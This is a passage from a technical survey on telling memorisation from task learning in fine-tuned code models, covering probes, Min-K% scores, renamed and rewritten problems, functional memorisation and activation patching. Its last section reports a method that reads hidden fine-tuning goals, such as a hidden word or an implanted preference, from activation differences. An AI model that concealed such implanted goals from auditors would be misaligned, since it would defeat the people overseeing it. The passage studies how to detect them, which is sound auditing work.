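| 1 | no | 46.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| 3 | no | 49.8 | 86.8 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| 5 | no | 51.5 | 87.1 | 60.1 | 74.9 |
| 6 | yes | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
| 8 | yes | 51.7 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

For position, there is almost no improvement at the sixth instruction. Accuracy falls as the program gets longer. This could be because the model works through the instructions and its errors add up, or because there are more places the robot might be.

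For direction, the linear probe's accuracy rises by more than eight points at the sixth instruction, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign of some recall. The robot's direction depends only on its starting direction and its turns, so the training data probably included the answer for most short sequences of turns. The two-layer probe's accuracy hardly rises. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model both recalls states and computes them.

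High accuracy on short programs could still come from the probe rather than the model, so the altered meanings provide a further check. By the end of training, the probes scored higher with the normal meanings than with the altered ones for programs of every length, including those too short to be in the training data. With the flip, the difference increased up to the fifth instruction and decreased after that. If the difference came from recalled states, it should have increased from the sixth instruction on.

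This test only excludes recall of an example with exactly the same instructions. In the six-instruction program `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker`, the fourth and fifth instructions cancel out, so the final grid is the same as without them. The training data may well include the shorter program or one like it. To use that example, however, the model would have to treat the two programs as equivalent, which already requires some information about what the instructions do.

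### What the final grid gives away

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two weaknesses in their control. The more serious is that the prompt included the final grids, which in the example show the robot one space east of where it started. If the hidden states contain a copy of that information, it helps a probe predict the robot's normal path but not its path under altered rules. The score would then drop under the altered rules even if the model had never followed the program step by step.

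The other weakness is that the probe's score may fall with the adversarial meanings because the task is harder. Normally, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` do not affect the robot's position or direction, but in the adversarial version they turn the robot, so the probe has to track more changes.

In the new experiment, Jin and Rinard used random programs instead of the model's own and replaced the final grids with copies of the starting grids. They also kept the meanings of the marker instructions and exchanged only those of `move`, `turnRight` and `turnLeft`.

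They also worked out when a drop shows that training put something into the model. The ideal control would be a second model, trained on programs whose instructions had the altered meanings from the start. Let a(T, P) be the accuracy of a probe for meanings P on a model trained with meanings T, with O for the original meanings and A for the altered ones. The ideal comparison is a(O, O) − a(A, O), which requires training the second model. The drop is a(O, O) − a(O, A), which does not. Jin and Rinard set two conditions:

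$$a(A,A) \ge a(O,O), \qquad a(O,A) \ge a(A,O)$$

The first means that the altered meanings are no harder to learn and probe than the original ones, which may not be true of the adversarial version. If the second also holds, then

$$a(O,O) - a(O,A)\ \le\ a(O,O) - a(A,O)$$

so the drop is never larger than the difference that the second model would have shown. For a swap of two instructions, both conditions should hold, because the two models differ only in which name goes with which instruction.

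This is useful because training a second model is often too expensive. The results, in approximate figures, also show how much the final grids may have mattered:

| Length of programs used for the probes | One layer: score | One layer: drop | Two layers: score | Two layers: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 (in training) | 48 | 12 | 51 | 15 |
| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 (not in training) | 52 | 4 | 58 | 7 |

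The probes scored higher on programs of unfamiliar lengths, but the scores dropped much less when the meanings changed. The scores alone would have suggested that the model handled unfamiliar lengths better. The drops of 4 and 7 points are the best evidence in either study that the model tracks states it could not simply have recalled. They are modest, perhaps partly because the model was also reading prompts unlike any it had trained on.

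Jin and Rinard also trained probes on familiar lengths and tested them on unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. The drops were positive in both directions, which suggests that the hidden states represent the robot similarly at familiar and unfamiliar lengths.

When only left and right were swapped, the difference was around zero. Jin and Rinard explain this by the similarity between a path and its mirror image. But this flip had produced drops of 1.7 to 5.9 points in the main experiment, where the final grids were visible. When they blanked out the final grids in a test in the study's appendix, the drops shrank to at most 0.7 points. The flip results may therefore depend a good deal on the final grids. The adversarial drops were more robust. With the final grids blank, they were still 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points for the robot's state after the last instruction the model had read.

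### How far the result extends

Rinard told MIT News that the model "develops an internal model of the simulated reality". The evidence supports the weaker claim that training made some facts about the robot readable in a form that matches what the instructions really do. Average accuracy does not show whether the remaining errors are random or whether the model has a rule wrong, such as what happens at an obstacle. Communications of the ACM compares the study with one in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys. The model planned usable routes, but a map reconstructed from its internal state contained nonexistent flyovers and street connections. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

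Neither of Jin and Rinard's studies included a control model trained to memorise. They could have made one by pairing each program with the before-and-after grids of a different program. They also averaged the hidden states over all layers, which makes it impossible to tell where in the network the robot's state becomes readable, or whether a single layer would have given a clearer result.

Programs with variables are a harder case. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports on a small laboratory model that performed well on programs that assign values to variables. Linear probes applied after each line to the model's best layer recovered the right value for 30.87 percent of the assigned variables and the complete state of the program only 8.90 percent of the time. The model may look up a value when it needs it instead of keeping a full list. A low probe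 score after training is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised its answers.

The results for real Python are less encouraging. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four large code models on reference solutions to short programming exercises, using probes to predict the final value of a variable. For three of the four models, the probes did at least 2.8 times as well as guessing from the whole vocabulary. But guessing only among the values already in the prompt, a stricter baseline, would be right about 31 percent of the time. The probes scored between 0.9 and 1.2 times this baseline, and none was reliably better. They could have been picking up values from the text without the model having computed anything.

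One could alter the meanings of Python operators too. For a parcel of 2 kg, the `parcel_fee` function returns 4.35 + 1.17 × 2 = 6.69. If `+` and `*` swapped meanings but the operation on the right still came first, it would return 4.35 × (1.17 + 2) = 13.79. Neither result appears in the code, so a probe cannot copy it from there. A pretrained model has already learned what `+` and `*` do, so the drop, like any probe score, also needs measuring before fine-tuning.

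## Comparing seen, held-out and altered examples

Task learning should carry over to held-out examples and to altered ones, such as a program with renamed variables but the same behaviour. Researchers have tested for both in hidden states and in outputs. Hidden states can differ for reasons unrelated to memory, so outputs are needed to tell whether a difference matters.

### The gap between seen and held-out examples

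With the fee functions, the comparison of hidden states could go like this:

1. Before fine-tuning, divide the functions at random into a set to train on and a set to hold out. Keep near-copies in the same set.
2. Run both sets through the model before and after fine-tuning, and save the hidden states.
3. For each function, compute a quantity that might reveal memorisation. One candidate is the cosine similarity between the function's hidden state and that of a copy with renamed variables.
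4. In each model, subtract the held-out average from the seen average.

Before fine-tuning, this gap should be close to zero, because the functions were assigned to the two sets at random. If a clear gap appears afterwards, it probably comes from training on the seen functions in particular, since both sets have the same format and require the same task. However, a gap of zero after fine-tuning is not evidence of task learning, because a model that learned nothing would also have no gap.

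People who did not train a model cannot divide its data at random, so they have to guess what it has seen. *The SWE Bench Illusion* reports a test in which models had to name the faulty file from a bug report alone, without seeing how the project was organised. Accuracy reached 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent on projects outside the benchmark. Memorisation could explain the difference, but so could file names that are easier to guess in some projects than in others.

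### Ranking training examples by Min-K%

*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison on code models with about 7 billion parameters. It ranks the fine-tuning examples by how well a model seems to know them, then compares the highest- and lowest-ranked examples instead of using a held-out set.

For the ranking they used Min-K% Prob, which considers only the tokens that the model found least likely:

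$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to token x_t given the tokens before it, and E contains the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Wang and colleagues set K to 20, so the score for a function of ten tokens uses only the two least likely. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (4.61 + 3.22) / 2 = 3.91. If training raises both to 0.5, the score falls to 0.69.

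A low score counts as a sign of memorisation. Any competent model can predict brackets and keywords, so an average over all tokens would reveal little. The rarest tokens should be hard for a model to predict unless the text was in its training data.

### Distances at layer 20

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct on OriGen, a dataset of about 222,000 instructions and answers in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They then paired strongly memorised examples with weakly memorised ones and measured the distance and angle between each pair's hidden states at layer 20. Both were larger after ordinary fine-tuning than before. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model treats the two groups in markedly different ways.

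They also fine-tuned the model with an information-bottleneck penalty, which is meant to make a representation keep what helps to predict the answer and discard the rest. If X is the input, Y the answer and Z a compressed version of the hidden state, the aim is to minimise

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other, and β determines how much prediction counts against compression. Nobody can calculate the first term directly for a language model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a small network that turns each hidden state into a probability distribution for Z, and penalised the model when this distribution departed from a fixed bell curve, the same one for every input.

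With the penalty, the distance and the angle between the groups shrank by more than half. The model also did better on human-written Verilog problems, at least on some counts. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Criterion | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with one attempt (Pass@1) | 34.6 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| At least one of ten attempts correct | 44.2 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
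| At least five of ten correct | 36.5 | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| All ten correct | 24.4 | 27.6 | 48.1 |

The penalty made the model much more consistent, but it did not widen the range of problems the model could solve at least once. The results are therefore better evidence of greater reliability than of more task learning. On HumanEval's Python exercises, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 56.7 to 61.6 percent with one attempt, and rose slightly with ten.

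The distances are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured the penalty's effect at layer 20, which is also their example of a layer where the penalty acts. Since the penalty pulls every input towards the same distribution, it could bring any two examples closer together, memorised or not. Measuring distances between examples within the same group would help test this. If those distances also halved, the shrinkage would have little to do with memorisation.

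The growth under ordinary fine-tuning has a similar problem. The ranking probably puts routine modules in one group and unusual ones in the other, and a model may separate these as part of learning Verilog. A researcher could check this by ranking held-out examples with the original model and measuring whether the routine and unusual ones also move apart after fine-tuning. If they did, the growth could be explained without memorisation of the training examples.

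### Whether the earlier model is a clean baseline

Wang and colleagues also computed Min-K% scores with the models before fine-tuning, both for the fine-tuning code and for TOFU, a set of invented author profiles that could not have been in the pretraining data. The code scored much lower than the profiles, and its scores overlapped substantially with those from the fine-tuned models. They conclude that the original models had already memorised much of the fine-tuning data. They call this a memorization barrier because they believe it makes it hard for ordinary fine-tuning to move the model out of a poor solution.

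If this is right, a before/after comparison can miss much of the memorisation, because a model that had already memorised an example might hardly change when trained on it again.

However, a low score may only mean that the code is predictable, like the 1000 in `to_grams`. Comparison with TOFU does not help to tell predictable code from memorised code, because TOFU consists of prose about made-up people. Verilog has a rigid syntax and many stock phrases, so it would probably get lower scores even from a model that had memorised none of it.

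Wang and colleagues tested the barrier by removing the lowest-scoring examples before fine-tuning. Removing 10 percent substantially improved Pass@1. But if these examples were merely predictable, the model had little to learn from them, and removing them would have let it train more on harder ones. The best share to remove for Pass@1 was 10 percent with DeepSeek-Coder and about 20 percent with CodeLlama, while DeepSeek-Coder's Pass@5 was highest after removing 30 percent.

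Verilog written after the original model's training ended would be a better reference than TOFU. If this new Verilog scored as low as OriGen, the low scores would reflect how predictable the code is. Either way, it is sensible to score every example before fine-tuning and compare seen and held-out examples that started with similar scores.

### The space between examples

Another way to look for memorisation is to examine points in representation space that no example occupies. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, did this with tiny transformers trained on an artificial language. The language had categories of 50 tokens each. Tokens from category M always came before tokens from category N, and tokens from P always came before tokens from Q. The training data left out some of the possible pairs.

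They averaged the input vectors of all M tokens and of all P tokens to find the centres of the two categories, M_c and P_c. They then created artificial tokens on the line between them:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,M_c + t\,P_c, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Early in training, the model predicted N for artificial tokens near the M centre and Q for those near the P centre, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. The model had therefore learned something about whole regions, including parts with no real tokens.

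In the largest model, with 128 numbers per vector, this structure had weakened by 76,000 training steps and later disappeared. Even at the exact centre of category M, the model gave N tokens very little probability, although it still usually predicted the right category after real M tokens. It had come to depend on the particular points it was trained on, which a test on familiar tokens would not have revealed.

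Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott used a second artificial language to calculate a limit on what task learning alone can achieve. Each sentence had six tokens, one from each of six categories of ten tokens, in one of two orders, which allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences. A model that knows the grammar perfectly but no particular sentence needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits to encode one. A model that guesses among all 60 tokens needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. Knowing the grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits per sentence on average, and a model that saves more than this on its training sentences must have stored information about individual sentences.

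At first, the savings on seen and held-out sentences rose together towards the limit of 14.51 bits. In the smallest of the three models, both stayed there. In the other two, the savings on seen sentences rose past the limit while those on held-out sentences fell.

Code has no such known limit, because nobody can calculate how probable a Python function is from the rules of programming alone, so researchers have to use performance on held-out functions instead. The artificial languages were also very simple, and some of the models trained on a few thousand sentences for 500,000 steps. Fine-tuning for a few epochs may never destroy the structure between examples, even if the model memorises some of them.

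### Renaming identifiers

In the artificial languages, the researchers knew exactly what a correct prediction looked like. With real code, the nearest equivalent is to change a problem in a controlled way and check the model's answer. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain this problem, with the comment and the first line as the prompt:

```
# A parcel costs 4.35 plus 1.17 per kilo.
def parcel_fee(kg):
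    return 4.35 + 1.17 * kg
```

If someone changes `kg` to `v7`, the right answer is `return 4.35 + 1.17 * v7`. A model that has learned to turn a description into a formula should get this right, but one that has memorised the sequence of tokens may write `kg`, which is now undefined.

Djiré and colleagues used renaming for tasks in which the model receives code, such as repairing a bug. They gave the variables random names, renaming more of them at each of five levels. For tasks that start from an English description, they reworded the description instead. With m_j as the model's average performance at level j, the steepest fall is the sensitivity score:

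$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

For example, a model that scores 0.9 on the original and 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 on the altered versions has a sensitivity of 0.5.

Most of the eight code models tested, which had 7 to 33 billion parameters, had sensitivities below 0.4 when writing programs from descriptions, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so memorisation is a plausible explanation. However, its sensitivity was much lower on CodeContests, another such collection in its training data, so the score does not identify everything a model has trained on.

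Two datasets that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data also had low sensitivities. Defects4J, a set of bugs from Java projects, scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and CVEFixes, a set of security patches, scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from these examples. They also consider the less favourable explanation that seeing many copies of an example teaches a model to tolerate small changes to it. If a model did badly on the original example, a low sensitivity is uninformative because the model had little performance to lose.

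Renaming can also make a problem harder for a model that has not memorised it. Replacing `kg` with `v7`, for example, removes the clue that the number is a weight. The drop in performance on held-out functions measures this effect, so the sign of memorisation is an extra drop on seen functions that was absent before fine-tuning.

### Rewriting the problem

A renamed problem still has essentially the same solution, so a model with a slightly flexible memory can pass the test. Rewriting removes this possibility by changing the solution while leaving the problem looking familiar. With parcels that weigh at least a kilo, one could write:

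```
# A parcel costs 4.35 for the first kilo
# plus 1.17 for each further kilo.
def parcel_fee(kg):
    return 4.35 + 1.17 * (kg - 1)
```

For a parcel of 3 kg, the right answer is now 6.69. A model that gives the old formula gets 7.86.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the rewriting of coding problems in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They changed one element of each reference solution and generated a new problem description to match. They then ran tests on the new solutions and had GPT-5 and four programmers check the problems. The programmers judged 91 percent of the rewritten problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, to be about as difficult as the originals. For the harder BigCodeBench, the figure was 79 percent.

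They summarise the results in an index, the successor to what they had called the Memorization Risk Index:

$$\text{HMI} = \text{Sim} \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{rewritten}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

HMI stands for Harmful Memorization Index. Acc is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and Sim is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten problems and the original solutions. Sim combines structural similarity with the share of tokens that would not need editing.

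Similarity alone would be a poor sign of memorisation, because a correct answer to a rewritten problem can closely resemble the original answer. The correct answer to the rewritten parcel problem has 16 tokens, counting the first line of the function, and differs from the original answer by four insertions, so their token similarity is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The index therefore multiplies similarity by the relative loss of accuracy. If a model solves 80 percent of the original problems and 72 percent of the rewritten ones, with an average similarity of 0.6, the relative loss is 8/80 = 0.1 and the index is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

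On MBPP+, the index for Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 0.062 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.050 with 1.5 billion and 0.033 with 3 billion. Larger versions scored between 0.031 and 0.037. A small model may score higher because it reproduces memorised answers more often, or because it is less able to identify what a small change in the description requires.

Multiplying two averages can also mislead. Suppose a model solves ten original problems and nine of their rewritten versions. The nine correct answers have a similarity of 0.7 to the original solutions, and the wrong one has a similarity of 0.1. The average similarity is 0.64 and accuracy falls by 0.1, so the index is 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064, although the one wrong answer barely resembled the original solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a version that counts only the similarity of failed answers, among problems whose originals the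 model solved. Here it gives 0.1 / 10 = 0.01.

An earlier version of the study contains a before/after experiment that shows why rewriting is worth the trouble. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP+ problems for up to 120 epochs, and tested it on the training problems, on three altered versions of them and on held-out problems. These are the percentages solved:

| Epochs | Original | Reworded | Garbled spelling | Rewritten | Held-out |
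|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7 | 42.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| 40 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 50.9 | 26.5 | 7.0 |
| 120 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 30.1 | 10.5 |

The gap between seen and held-out problems grew from about 6 points to 62, so the model had memorised much of its training data. But it solved almost as many reworded problems as originals, and its score on problems with garbled spelling nearly doubled. Anyone who tested it only with changes of wording would have concluded that it had learned the task.

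The rewritten problems showed that the model had memorised solutions, because after training it mostly answered them with solutions close to the ones it had trained on. Before training, its answers had a similarity of 0.13 to the original solutions and 0.17 to the correct new ones. After 120 epochs, similarity to the original solutions had risen to 0.68, and similarity to the correct new ones to 0.27.

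This is an extreme case because training ran for so many epochs on a few hundred short exercises. It still gives some support to Djiré and colleagues' concern that a model can tolerate small changes to an example it has memorised.

Failing a rewritten problem in this way does not prove memorisation either. In the current version of the study, supervised fine-tuning also raised the index on held-out problems. These problems were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have memorised them during fine-tuning. It may have learned them in pretraining, or it may have become more inclined to write the usual solution to a familiar-looking problem. Zhang and colleagues say that the index does not establish whether an example was in the training data.

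Researchers can rewrite held-out problems as well as seen ones to distinguish memorisation from a general habit. If the model ignores "for the first kilo" in 30 percent of the rewritten problems in each set, it has probably learned a habit from fee functions in general. If it ignores the words in 50 percent of the seen problems and 30 percent of the held-out ones, the extra 20 points are evidence that it memorised particular solutions.

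### The same behaviour in different code

Rewriting tests whether a model falls back on an old solution. Functional memorisation, where the old logic reappears in different text, needs another test. Meeus and colleagues compared a target model, which had trained on the function, with a reference model, an earlier checkpoint that ideally had not. They prompted both with the function's first line and the code before it, ran the original function and the two answers on the same inputs, and calculated the share of inputs with matching results:

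$$\text{sim}_{\text{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\big]$$

Here x is the original function, x* is the model's version, and Exec records everything the program does with input I_k, including errors and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The target model's version matched the original on at least 80 percent of inputs.
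- Its text overlapped little with the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure based on shared sequences of up to four tokens.
- The reference model's version matched on fewer than 80 percent of inputs.

Real functions often depend on other files or websites, so Meeus and colleagues used a coding agent to build a suitable environment for each one. For each function, the agent wrote ten sets of inputs and took two to five minutes, depending on the language. About 90 percent of the functions gave a usable result. They studied functions of 10 to 50 lines with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules.

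Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of these functions were functionally memorised, depending on the model and the programming language. One of the original functions contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model, OLMo 3 32B after further training, restructured the code but matched 80 percent of the results, while the reference model's version matched none.

For OLMo 3 32B, text overlap missed 92.2 percent of the functions that running the code had flagged. It also went wrong in the other direction, since 66.9 percent of the functions flagged by text overlap were not functionally equivalent to the originals. `parcel_fee` shows how both can happen. Suppose the prompt contains only the first line, without the prices. If a model continues with

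```
    base, rate = 4.35, 1.17
    return base + rate * kg
```

it has reproduced the function's behaviour exactly, but not its text. If it writes `return 4.50 + 1.20 * kg`, it shares all the structure and none of the results.

The 66.9 percent figure means that text overlap is weak evidence about whether the model reproduced the logic. It is not a false-alarm rate for memorisation, because a model that copies a long comment word for word has memorised that comment, even if the code below it does something else.

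Meeus and colleagues looked for a substitute for running the code that needed fewer resources. The best was a language model acting as judge, which detected 68 percent of functionally equivalent answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Because only about 2 percent of the answers were equivalent, roughly 58 percent of those it flagged would be equivalent.

The reference model is the weakest part of the design, because it lacks the rest of the later training as well as the example being tested. The Python functions that OLMo 3 reproduced in different code had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce in text or behaviour. With so many variants, the model may have learned their common logic as a rule. Leaving out the one function might then have changed nothing, in which case reproducing it would not count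 as memorisation under the counterfactual definition.

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they detected may be better generalisation. They reduced this risk by leaving descriptions out of the prompts, so that a model had little to work from except memory. A further check would be to test the target model on held-out functions with equally many near-duplicates. If it reproduced the behaviour of those functions too, it would have learned the shared logic.

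### Accuracy before copying begins

Tracking when a model first gets its training problems right can also help. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) checked whether a model's final answer to each mathematics training problem was right and whether its reasoning copied the training solution. A model's pre-memorisation accuracy is the accuracy it reaches before it starts to copy.

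For example, a model might solve one training problem in 2 of 10 attempts after the first epoch, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. After the fourth, it solves the problem in all 10 attempts, but it has begun to copy the given solution. Its pre-memorisation accuracy on that problem is 70 percent. If it solves another problem in 1 of 10 attempts after each epoch until it begins to copy, its pre-memorisation accuracy on that problem is 10 percent, although the finished model solves both problems every time.

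This accuracy, averaged over the training set, closely predicted accuracy on test problems, with an R² of about 0.9 or more for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For individual problems, it also indicated whether the model would still answer correctly after small changes to the question. Researchers can therefore learn something about generalisation from training problems alone if they have enough checkpoints from the early epochs.

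The method needs problems with several acceptable solutions. A mathematics problem can usually be solved through many lines of reasoning, so a model can be right without copying. `parcel_fee` has one obvious solution, and a model that works it out will write the same tokens as one that remembers it. Longer programs leave more room for variation, but a researcher would still have to decide how much overlap counts as copying.

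### Reading hidden states and outputs together

For the fee functions, a suitable test could compare the model's hidden states for each problem and its rewritten version at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the function body. If the model answers from memory, the two states may be nearly the same, because the changed words make little difference to what it writes next. Higher similarity for seen problems than for held-out ones would suggest memorisation if that difference was absent before fine-tuning.

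Combined with the outputs, it could be read as follows:

| Hidden states of seen and held-out problems | Outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Correct in both sets, including renamed and rewritten problems | Task learning, if the earlier model failed them |
| Different | Old formula given more often for seen rewritten problems | Memorised solutions |
| Different | Correct in both sets, including rewritten problems | The model recognises seen problems but does not depend on having seen them |
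| Alike | Old formula given more often for seen rewritten problems | Memorised solutions that the hidden-state measure misses |
| Alike | Old formula given equally often in both sets | A habit learned from fee functions in general |
| Alike | Originals correct, renamed problems wrong in both sets | Reliance on informative names |

When hidden states and outputs disagree, the outputs are better evidence of whether the model answered from memory. A hidden-state measure may miss memorisation because it uses the wrong layer, or because averaging over all tokens hides a change at just two of them.

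Researchers can also use the model's outputs to test a hidden-state measure. For each seen problem, they record whether the model gave the old formula for the rewritten version, then check how well the measure predicts this. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the measure predicts answering from memory no better than chance, however large the average difference between seen and held-out problems. Wang and colleagues did not run this check on their distances at layer 20. They showed that the penalty changed both the distances and the test scores, but not that the examples furthest apart were the ones the model had memorised.

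## Tracing which internal changes produce the answers

Similarity scores, probes and comparisons of seen with held-out examples can show that a model's hidden states changed when its answers did, but not that the new hidden states cause the new answers. To test for a cause, a researcher has to intervene inside the model, for example by copying in a hidden state from another run or model, removing a component, or adding a vector such as the average difference between the model's hidden states before and after training.

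### Patching a code question

Researchers call the copying of hidden states activation patching. Suppose a model has to complete the last line of this test:

```
def parcel_fee(kg):
    return 3 + 2 * kg

assert parcel_fee(2) ==
```

The right next token is 7. With a rate of 1 instead of 2, it would be 5. The model gets both versions right, and the researcher wants to know where inside it the rate affects the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as two prompts and three runs:

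1. Run the model on the prompt with a rate of 2 and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the prompt with a rate of 1 and record the answer.
3. Run it on the prompt with a rate of 1 again, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one from the same place.

If the answer moves from 5 towards 7, the copied state was sufficient to change it. The researcher then repeats the third run for other tokens and layers. Du and colleagues express the result as a share of the difference between the first two runs:

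$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Each ℓ is the logit of the token 7, the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit is 12 in the first (clean) run, 4 in the second (corrupt) run, and 11 after copying the state at the rate token in layer 2. F is then (11 − 4) / (12 − 4) ≈ 0.88. If copying at the rate token in layer 20 gives an F of 0.05, and copying at the final token in layer 20 gives 0.95, the information has moved from the rate token to the final token between layers 2 and 20.

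This does not yet show that the model calculates anything, because the state at the final token may simply contain the finished answer. A second pair of prompts helps. Let the run that receives the copied state use `4 + 1 * kg`, for which the right answer is 6:

| Answer after patching | Calculation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 + 1 × 2 | The answer does not depend on the copied state |
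| 7 | 3 + 2 × 2 | The copied state contained the finished answer, or both prices |
| 8 | 4 + 2 × 2 | The copied state contained only the rate, and the model calculated with it |

An answer of 8 would be good evidence of a calculation, because it is the right answer to neither prompt.

Patching can also trace a memorised answer. Suppose the model was trained on this test and writes 7 even when the rate in the prompt is 1. The researcher can run the model again with the function renamed `letter_fee`, then use the hidden states from that run to replace the ones wherever the original name occurs. If the answer changes to 5, the original name had triggered the recall.

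To compare a model before and after training, the researcher runs both versions on the same prompt and copies hidden states from one into the other. Like cosine similarity, this method suits a checkpoint and its fine-tuned copy, but not models trained from different seeds.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary.

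Suppose the model needs one component to supply the fixed charge and another to supply the rate. Restoring only one does not bring the answer back, but breaking either one is enough to lose it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking one has no effect.

If a model has both memorised a function and learned to calculate fees, a researcher who breaks the recall may still get the right answer from the calculation. The recall then appears to play no part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70 percent of a disrupted component's contribution, so only about 30 percent of its effect was visible.

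A researcher can also remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. This is cruder than patching because it disturbs everything the component does, including functions unrelated to the question. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because a well-chosen pair of prompts changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. But removal needs no second prompt, and it can be informative when a researcher suspects that fine-tuning added something small.

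### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used removal to test whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or adapts old ones. They pretrained small transformers mostly to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b.

In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model could therefore count the a's and add one. This gives the right answer for a string with four a's and five b's, but if the string has four a's and nine b's, it gives 5 instead of 9.

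Models that had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining used the shortcut and did well only on test strings with the same regularity. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small, localised transformation of an ability the model already had. To find it, they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task.

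They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task. Models that had practised counting b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. A baseline model that had learned to count only b's took 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and only with a higher learning rate. The models with the shortcut were not much faster than the baseline, so for them the removal of neurons is better evidence of a wrapper.

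A test with more natural text gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues took models that wrote short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, a classifier found twists in 12 percent of the stories. Thirty steps of retraining raised the figure to 56 percent. A control model that had never been trained on twists also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent.

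Fine-tuning sometimes altered the old computation. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, it changed which letters the model attended to. The models were also small and most of the tasks were artificial, so the presence of a wrapper in a code model should be tested rather than assumed.

In a code model, a wrapper could easily be mistaken for task learning. Suppose the comment above every fee function mentions the fixed charge before the rate. The pretrained model can already copy numbers from a comment into code, so fine-tuning only has to teach it a rule that adds the first number to the second number times the argument. This rule works on every held-out function with the same kind of comment, but fails when the rate comes first, as in "1.17 per kilo, plus a charge of 4.35". The model would not have memorised individual functions or learned how fees work.

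### What the average difference reveals

Instead of looking for an old ability under the new behaviour, a researcher can isolate what fine-tuning added to the hidden states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the hidden states in the middle layer,

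$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}$$

and averaged it over the texts. They then added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered ordinary requests.

The answers shifted towards the subject of the fine-tuning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false claims about baking wrote about a cake-baking method. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences, and adding the difference made it write about cats.

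To measure how much the differences reveal, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 guess what each of 33 models was trained on. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and each had learned false facts, bad advice, a hidden word or a liking for cats. Given the method's results and five test prompts, GPT-5 identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without those results, it identified 39 percent, even with 50 test prompts.

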